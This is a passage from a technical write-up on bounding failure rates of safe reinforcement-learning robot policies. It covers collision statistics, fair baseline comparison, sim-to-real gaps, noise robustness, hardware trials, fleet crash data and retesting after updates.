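The ratio of 1,000 collisions to the observed three is 333. The more common two-sided 95% interval around it runs from about 114 to about 1,600, so a reduction of at least 110-fold is a reasonable claim without a correction for selection. Three collisions are far too few to support a figure as precise as "333 times safer".

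All of these bounds are for particular frozen policies. They don't cover the variation between one training run and the next.

### Why the runs are the sample

The Poisson calculation needs independent events, but a robot at the edge of a hazard on step 500 is still near it on step 501, and the layout usually stays the same for the whole run. Ten million actions therefore cover only about 10,000 layouts, plus one more for each reset.

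The number of actions makes the test look far more thorough than it is. Suppose that one layout in 10,000 has a trap where the robot always collides. The probability that none of the test's 10,000 layouts has such a trap is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If every action instead had an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of causing a collision, the probability of 10 million actions without a collision would be about 10⁻⁴³.

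The three collisions occurred in three different runs. If each run counts as one observation, the exact binomial bound is 0.078% per run. Dividing by 1,000 actions gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ per action again, so counting by run or by action gives the same result when collisions are this rare and spread out.

The upper bound would be higher if collisions came in clusters. Suppose that all three collisions came from one incident, and that every incident causes exactly three. The test then contains only one independent event, and the upper bound is 4.74 incidents, or 14.2 collisions, per 10 million actions, which is almost twice as high as before. Such clusters are unlikely because the reset rule sends the robot to a new layout after every collision. Without that rule, a robot that wobbled across the edge of one hazard could add several collisions to the count within seconds.

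For a baseline with many collisions per run, a tester can avoid the Poisson assumption by *bootstrapping*. A program draws 10,000 runs at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and adds up their collisions. It does this many times, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the count is, including the effect of clusters of collisions within runs.

A test of 10,000 runs is long for this field. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* evaluated each finished policy on 100 episodes, which by the rule of three can only rule out failure rates above about 3%.

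An even longer test would be practical. The optimized version of the filtered PPO system runs 10 million actions in about 9.7 hours, so 100 million would take about four days.

### Did the robot keep to its risk limit?

The observed rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is for collisions, while the risk limit of 10⁻⁵ is for unsafe actions. One collision can account for up to 60 unsafe actions, so the ratio of the two numbers, about 30, doesn't measure how much safer the robot was than promised.

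If the robot never braked, a limit of 10⁻⁵ would allow about 100 unsafe actions in 10 million. Three collisions can produce up to 180, so the robot may have exceeded its strictest limit with only three collisions. The limit of 10⁻⁴ that Kim and colleagues used for training would allow 1,000 unsafe actions, well above 180.

Leaving out the steps on which the robot brakes can change this result in either direction:

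- If the robot was already braking for the last 40 of the 60 steps before each collision, only 20 actions per collision count as unsafe. The total is 60, which is within the allowance of 100.
- If the robot also spent half of the whole test braking, only 5 million accepted actions remain. The allowance falls to 50, and the same 60 unsafe actions exceed it.

The number of collisions is therefore not enough to tell whether the robot met the risk limit. That depends on the fraction of accepted actions that were unsafe, which Kim and colleagues did record. They plot this fraction against the risk limit for production planning and for the chatbot, but for the robot they plot only reward against collisions and the scaling result. This is the most important gap in the experiment, since the method's main promise is that the system will stay within a limit the user sets.

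Even with that plot, the test would be too short to confirm a limit of 10⁻⁵. If each collision makes 60 actions unsafe and braking is rare, a system exactly at the limit averages 1.67 collisions in 10 million actions and has three or more in about 23% of tests. The observed count is therefore compatible with a system that meets the limit. It is also compatible with one that exceeds the limit, because the upper bound of 7.75 collisions corresponds to an unsafe share of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

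Even a test with no collisions wouldn't have been enough, because the upper bound would still be three collisions, or up to 180 unsafe actions. Confirming the limit at 95% confidence takes about 18 million actions if no collisions occur, or about 47 million if three occur.

The count supports a limit of 10⁻⁴ as long as the robot brakes on less than about a quarter of its steps. After the correction for 30 combinations, the upper bound on the unsafe share is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵.

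### Is the comparison fair?

The baselines have no filter and no fallback. A PPO-Lagrangian policy must carry out every action it samples, whereas the filtered robot can reject an action and brake instead. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of the whole system, including parts unrelated to conservative testing.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, even approximate filters can sharply reduce or eliminate violations during training, as long as they don't block too many actions. The filtered agents matched or exceeded the performance of constrained baselines. Some of the 333-fold reduction would therefore probably remain with a much simpler filter.

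The ablations are a better test of what is new in the method, because they also have a filter and use the same fallback. If the full method has far fewer collisions than an ablation at the same reward, having a filter can't be the reason. But the ablations still differ from the full method in more than one way. The full method trains the policy for another 30 million actions with the filter in place, so the policy can adapt to it, and replaces old records with new ones. It is also unclear whether the ablations use the margin. The earlier version of the paper describes conservative testing as disabled in the ablations, but the appendix of the published version lists the same margin of 0.01 as for the full method.

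Two cleaner comparisons would need little extra work. The first would keep the adapted policy and replace only its classifier with one trained by cross-entropy, which would isolate the effect of the new loss. The second uses data already collected. At the risk limit just above 1, the filter should accept nearly everything, so the collision count at that setting shows roughly how safe the adapted policy is without the filter. Dividing that count by the count at a strict limit gives the factor by which the filter reduces collisions.

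#### Equal reward and equal exposure

Collisions must be compared at the same reward, which Kim and colleagues make possible by plotting reward against collisions for every setting. PPO-Lagrangian has several points on that plot because it was run with a range of cost limits. The figure of 1,000 to 3,000 collisions is for policies at the same reward level as the filtered robot.

Comparing policies at equal reward also mostly corrects for idling. Suppose a robot gets stuck at the edge of a hazard halfway through every run and brakes until the end. Its remaining actions are safe, so its collision rate per action is about half that of an equally risky robot that keeps moving. But it also stops earning reward, so to match the other robot's reward, it would have to drive faster or more directly. Reporting collisions per goal reached would account for idling without requiring equal reward.

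Resets also affect exposure. Judging by the share of unsafe actions in its records, ordinary PPO collides about 2.5 times per 1,000 actions, so it resets often and rarely drives for long in one layout. The safest systems finish nearly every run in the layout where they started. The effect is small for PPO-Lagrangian, because its 1,000 to 3,000 collisions cause resets in at most 10% to 30% of runs.

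The same reset rule has to apply to every system. According to the appendix, the baselines ran in the "default environment", which presumably includes the reset. If it didn't, the baselines' counts would include every step inside a hazard instead of only each entry.

#### Few trained policies

The appendix describes one filtered system for each of the three starting policies. But for production planning, Kim and colleagues ran 100 experiments with different seeds and reported averages with standard errors.

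Average cost is much easier to measure than a rate of rare collisions, but even it can vary widely between seeds. Tetteh and Fleming report average costs on the racetrack with cones of 45.1 (standard deviation 17.7) for the algorithm FOCOPS and 46.9 (standard deviation 10.1) for the algorithm CUP.

The direction of the result probably holds, because only an extreme spread between training runs would erase a hundredfold difference. The size of the reduction is less certain. If a second training run had produced a robot with 30 collisions, it would still be much safer than PPO-Lagrangian with 1,000, but the reduction would be 33-fold.

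#### How strong is PPO-Lagrangian at a near-zero limit?

PPO-Lagrangian may also be a weak baseline in this range. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared it with a *shield*, a filter that allows only actions that keep the risk within a limit. PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization seemed to perform poorly under small cost limits, so the study raised the limit to 0.5. On two simple tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization then roughly met the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge. According to the study, the multiplier probably adapted too slowly.

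Those runs lasted only a million steps. Kim and colleagues trained for at least 300 million, so a slow multiplier is a less likely explanation for their baselines' collisions. The strictest setting, a cost limit of 0, still has a different problem. The excess cost can never be negative, so the multiplier rises after every batch with a collision and never falls. The policy can then become steadily more cautious, and high reward is hard to reach. PPO-Lagrangian's range of 1,000 to 3,000 collisions shows what a widely used method achieves with a large budget, but not what the best unfiltered method could achieve.

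*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presented SSAC, an algorithm whose converged policy violated no constraints in Safety Gym. Constrained baselines with a limit of zero still had a few violations. SSAC did collide a few times early in training. A policy with an external safety monitor earned about the same reward but learned more slowly.

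This result weakens the idea that very low collision rates were previously out of reach, although the strength of the evidence from zero collisions depends on how many actions were tested. Matching the uncorrected bound for the filtered robot would take about 3.9 million actions without a collision. It would make sense to give SSAC the same 10-million-action test, with the same reset rule and at the same reward.

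### A checklist for reporting collision counts

1. Define a collision, including what happens after one and whether staying in a hazard counts again. Apply the same definition to every system.
2. Give the number of collisions, actions and runs, and the number of runs with at least one collision.
3. Attach a unit to every rate. Three collisions in 10,000 runs are 3 × 10⁻⁷ per action but 3 × 10⁻⁴ per run.
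4. Calculate the upper confidence bound from whole runs, and give the confidence level.
5. List every policy and threshold that went through the test, and correct for all of them if the reported count is the best one.
6. If the system has a risk limit, measure violations in the unit of that limit and plot them against each limit tested.
7. Report how often the robot took the default action, and how many collisions happened while it was braking.
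8. Give the reward and the number of goals reached next to each collision count.
9. Include the same policy with its filter switched off, and a baseline with a simple filter and the same fallback.
10. Train several policies with different seeds and report the count for each one.
11. Add up the data for every stage of training, including any separate classifier, and count the collisions in those stages if the robot is to learn on real hardware.

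## Whether the bound holds when conditions change

A test bound covers only the conditions that produced the test episodes. For example, the bound of 0.078% per run for Kim and colleagues' filtered robot applies only to runs with the same simulated physics, sensors and random layouts. A real robot might slip on dust, misread distances or meet a floor plan that the simulator never generates. The exact binomial bound assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and running more test episodes does not make this true.

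### Adding the gap to the bound

The simplest correction uses the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P describe episodes in simulation and Q episodes in deployment. If the distance between them is at most ε, then

Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + ε

because failure is one of the events that the definition covers. With ε = 1%, it is possible to pair simulated and real episodes so that 99% of the pairs are identical. The other 1% can differ in any way, and in the worst case all of those real episodes fail. A tested bound of 0.1% therefore becomes 1.1%.

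Even a small gap ε can make up most of the total bound. If ε is 1%, ten times as many test episodes could lower the tested bound from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total would only fall from 1.1% to 1.01%. For a risk limit of 10⁻⁵ per episode, ε has to be below 10⁻⁵.

Small differences from the simulator also add up during an episode. If the next state's distribution is at most η away from the simulated one at every step, the distance between the real and simulated distributions of T-step trajectories can reach 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ. Over 1,000 steps, this is about 1% for η = 0.001% and 63% for η = 0.1%.

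However, total variation can be far too pessimistic. If the real floor has 1% less friction than the simulated one and the physics has little randomness, nearly every real trajectory differs slightly from every simulated one. The distance is then close to 1, so the bound is useless, even if the robot collides no more often than in simulation.

### Comparing outcomes instead of whole episodes

Vincent and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the total costs of the episodes. They measure the gap by the *one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*:

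α = the largest value, over all x, of P(simulated cost ≤ x) − P(real cost ≤ x)

This distance grows when high costs are more common in reality than in simulation, and stays at zero when they are less common. When an episode can only succeed or fail, α is the increase in failure probability from simulation to reality, and the corrected bound is the exact binomial bound plus α. The arithmetic is the same as for total variation, but a small difference in friction matters only if it causes failures.

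The other bounds need similar changes:

- For value-at-risk, the tester moves to a stricter quantile. To bound the cost that at most 5% of real episodes exceed, with α = 1%, the tester bounds the cost that at most 4% of simulated episodes exceed.
- For the average cost and conditional value-at-risk, the tester raises a further fraction α of the episodes to the maximum cost. With a maximum of 1,000, α = 1% adds at most 10 to the bound on the average.

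Without a correction, the stated confidence can be far too high. Suppose a policy fails in 0.5% of simulated episodes but 1% of real ones. It has a 22% chance of completing 299 simulated episodes without a failure, and the resulting bound of 0.997% would be below the real failure rate. The procedure's confidence for this policy is therefore 78% instead of 95%. If the policy fails in only 0.1% of simulated episodes but still 1% of real ones, the confidence drops to 26%, because the policy is more likely to complete the simulated test without a failure.

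Vincent and colleagues tested the corrected bound on MuJoCo's simulated Ant by varying the spread of its starting states, using values of α from 0 to 15 percentage points. The bound held at its stated confidence level whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α.

### Estimating the gap

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α "may be challenging". Real trials are the obvious way to estimate it, but for a single policy they make the simulation redundant. It takes 299 real trials without a failure to show that the real failure rate is at most 1%, and this requires no simulator. Adding an estimated gap to a bound from simulation can only give a weaker result.

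Comparing the full cost distributions takes even more data. With 100 real trials, the standard 95% margin for this comparison is about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 15,000 trials.

Simulation becomes useful when there is outside evidence about the gap between simulation and reality. An engineer could measure the gap on earlier policies and assume that it carries over to the new one, which is reasonable if the policies behave similarly. The engineer could also measure sensor noise, friction and delay separately and add them to the simulator. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns an egg, Vincent and colleagues drew the egg's density from 700 to 1,200 kg/m³ and its sliding friction from 0.8 to 1.2. The resulting bound applies to an egg drawn at random from these ranges, but doesn't guarantee the same performance for the heaviest or most slippery egg.

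### Noise, delay and altered dynamics

A tester can also check each condition separately. GS and colleagues did this for the 12 policies from their nominal test, running 10,000 episodes per setting with the same definition of failure and the same 5% risk limit.

They added random noise to the sensor readings, the actions or both, at 0%, 5% and 10% of each quantity's range. With Gaussian noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot had these results:

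| Sensor noise | Actuator noise | Missed goal | Cost above 100 | Either failure | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |
| 0% | 5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.5% | pass |
| 0% | 10% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% | pass |
| 5% | 0% | 31.0% | 11.2% | 38.9% | 40.0% | fail |
| 10% | 0% | 62.0% | 15.2% | 67.4% | 68.5% | fail |
| 10% | 10% | 63.1% | 15.1% | 68.2% | 69.2% | fail |

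Actuator noise had almost no effect on the policy, but sensor noise severely degraded its performance. Adding 5% sensor noise also raised the PPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate from 13.7% to 85.7%. Missed goals rose from 10.1% to 83.1%, and episodes over the cost budget rose from 3.7% to 18.5%.

Most of the new failures were therefore task failures, where the noise kept the robot from finding its goal. But safety failures also became about five times as common for both robots, and the average cost barely reflected this. For the point robot, it rose only from 29.3 to 31.8 with 5% Gaussian noise. With 5% uniform noise it fell to 26.1, even though the share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 2.1% to 8.2%.

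The ant trained with ordinary PPO exceeded its cost budget in 97.5% of normal episodes but in none with 5% sensor noise. This ant incurs cost by running too fast, and with noisy sensors it failed its task in 86% of episodes. It would therefore have appeared perfectly safe under noise in a test that counted only safety failures.

GS and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations of up to 0.06, and the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot passed in all nine settings. This is hard to reconcile with its 25% failure rate under 5% uniform sensor noise, since an effective adversary with a 6% limit could cause at least as many failures. Either the two kinds of noise use different scales or the attack is weak, so these passes provide little evidence of worst-case safety.

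#### Changes to the car and its surroundings

Changing the car's mass and friction by 25% in either direction had little effect on the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate, which stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%. The policy failed the test in all nine settings, mainly because its failure rate was very close to the 5% limit before the changes.

Delaying the policy's actions slightly lowered its failure rate, from 4.6% of episodes with no delay to 4.2% with a delay of five steps. GS and colleagues describe this policy as unreliable under delay, but by their own figures it passed seven of the 12 delay settings, including all six with a delay of two or five steps. Its average reward fell, however, from 23.4 to 18.6. The delayed car probably made less progress and crossed fewer hazards, and the test requires only that it reach a goal.

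New layouts had much larger effects. The table gives the share of episodes with a missed goal, followed by the share with a cost above 100:

| Layout | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0% / 19.5% | 10.1% / 3.7% | 1.6% / 3.0% |
| "Mild" change | 0.0% / 90.9% | 61.6% / 1.5% | 14.1% / 4.8% |
| "Hard" change | 0.0% / 68.3% | 45.7% / 3.8% | 11.1% / 4.7% |

Under the same change, PPO kept reaching goals by driving through hazards, while PPO-Lagrangian mostly stayed within its budget but stopped reaching goals. The layouts labeled "mild" were harder than those labeled "hard" for all three policies, so an engineer may guess wrong about which change is worse.

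### From passing settings to an operating range

GS and colleagues combine the passing settings into an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the operator may use the policy. Because they correct for testing nine noise settings per grid, they can say with 90% confidence that every passing setting has a true failure rate of at most 5%. Under Gaussian noise, the point robot is certified only for clean sensors with actuator noise of 0%, 5% or 10%.

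If every real episode takes place under one of the passing settings, the overall failure rate is at most 5% however often each setting occurs, because it is a weighted average of rates that are all at most 5%. But a small share of episodes under other settings can push it above 5%. Going by the observed rates, the point robot would exceed 5% overall if more than about 6% of its episodes had 5% sensor noise. The operator therefore needs some way to measure the noise and stop the robot when the noise is too high.

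The certificate covers only the tested points. If a policy is safe at 5% and 10% actuator noise, it is plausibly safe at 7% too, but the test doesn't prove it. A policy close to the limit can also pass at a larger variation and fail at a smaller one. When GS and colleagues randomized the car's dynamics without adding sensor noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy passed at a variation of 25% but failed at 0%, 10% and 50%. The observed failure rates at 0% and 25% were 4.6% and 4.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, so it would be unwise to treat 25% as a special safe setting.

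The 90% confidence also applies to each grid separately. The car's seven grids contain 75 settings in total, counting repeats. An operator who wants 90% confidence across all seven grids would have to divide the error rate by 75 instead of by the size of each grid.

### Obstacles larger than those in training

A policy can pass every test at one obstacle size and still have almost no safety margin at a larger one. Hao studied this in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (November 2026), using a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal without touching two pillars. The policy's inputs are the arm's position and velocity and the goal. It gets no information about the pillars, but it can learn roughly where they stand because their normal positions never change, though they drift a little during an episode. During training, each pillar has a radius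 of 30 mm.

If the reward penalizes only collisions, passing 1 mm from a pillar is as good as passing 50 mm from it. Every step costs something, so training favours a short path that skims the surface. Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar, proportional to

((80 − clearance) / 80)²

where the clearance is in millimetres. The penalty is a quarter of its maximum at 40 mm and reaches the maximum at the surface.

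The minimum clearance was 47.9 mm with this penalty and 9.6 mm without it. Hao tested pillars with radii of up to 55 mm. A 25 mm increase in radius uses up the 9.6 mm margin but leaves about 23 mm of the 47.9 mm margin. Over 30 training seeds, policies with the penalty reached the goal without a collision in more than 88% of episodes at every radius. Without it, success fell below 10% at the largest radius. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger was a poor substitute, producing a safety margin in only one or two of ten seeds.

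The extra clearance made paths about 19% longer. The margin is also fixed, since the policy can't detect that a pillar has grown, and success declined at the largest radii. A success rate of 88% is far from a low collision rate, but the study suggests that recording the smallest clearance in each episode would be a useful addition to an ordinary test. This takes almost no extra effort and helps distinguish a policy that stays well clear of obstacles from one that narrowly avoids contact.

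### From simulation to a humanoid and a drone

In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues transferred policies trained with robust safe gradient flow to two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, without further training on the hardware.

The policies were trained under varied simulated conditions to prepare them for the change. The humanoid faced random pushes, different floor friction, and errors in its joint sensors and estimated centre of mass. For the drone, the simulation varied thrust, drag, velocity and delays. The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while obstacles moved around it, some straight towards it.

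Mestres and colleagues report that the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and that the humanoid performed its whole-body movements. The videos show that the transfer can work, but the paper does not report the number of hardware trials, so we can't calculate a failure bound from them.

The bound would depend on the number of clean trials as follows:

| Clean hardware trials | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
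|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Training used a risk limit of 10% per episode for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. Checking these limits on hardware would take 29 clean trials for the humanoid and 59 for the drone. At ten seconds per episode, that is about five minutes of movement and ten minutes of flight, plus time for resets. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean flights, or more than eight hours in the air.

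### Evidence after release

Deployment supplies the evidence that simulation lacks, because real use includes the actual sensors, weather and people. Suppose a robotaxi operator counts serious crashes. The figures here are invented, and the bounds use the Poisson distribution:

| Total miles | Serious crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
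| 5 million | 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 20 million | 5 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 50 million | 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The observed rate hardly changes after the first row, but the upper bound falls by almost two thirds between 5 million and 50 million miles. Each bound is valid only if the data are analyzed once, at a planned point, so an operator who checks every month needs an anytime-valid test.

Very rare events take much longer to test for. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the operator needs about 300 million miles with no fatal crash, or 474 million with one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about five and a half years to cover 300 million miles.

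Conditions can change during that time. If the first 50 million miles come from a warm, dry city and the fleet then moves to a snowy one, the old miles provide little evidence about driving on ice. Pooling the miles from both cities would hide a problem in the new one for a long time. The operator should count the new city's miles separately. After a first million miles there without a serious crash, the bound is again 3.0 serious crashes per million miles.

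### When a new version needs a new test

The software will also change, and the exact bound applies only to the frozen system that was tested. A new version needs a new test if the change could alter any action. New network weights or a different filter threshold clearly require one, and a slower processor can too if it delays the actions. Changing the text of a log message normally doesn't require a new test.

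A robot may need to be tested again when conditions change, even if its software stays the same. Replacing a lidar, moving to a different type of building or raising the speed limit can each put the robot outside the conditions covered by the original test.

Sometimes the operator can reuse old recordings. The new version receives the recorded sensor readings, and the program compares its actions with those that the old version took. If all the actions in an episode match, the new version would have had the same outcome. If any action differs, the tester counts the episode as a failure, because the recording can't show what would have happened next. This gives

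P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails or the versions choose different actions)

and the exact binomial bound applies to the right-hand side. For example, if 5,000 recorded episodes contain no collisions and the versions differ in three of them, the 95% upper bound is about 0.16%. The episodes must be independent and come from current conditions, and the developers must not have used them to make the update. A policy that samples its actions also has to use the recorded random numbers. The method works well for small fixes, but a retrained network would probably choose at least one different action in almost every episode.

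If a failure prompted the update, the episode with that failure is now development data and can't count towards the new test.

Frequent releases also bring back the problem of multiple candidates. An operator who wants 95% confidence over all releases can allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous rate for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. With a 1% risk limit and no failures allowed, the first release needs 368 test episodes, the second 437 and the third 505. Each later release needs about 69 more than the one before. Running these extra episodes takes little effort in a simulator, but they may be a good reason to release less often when the tests require real driving.
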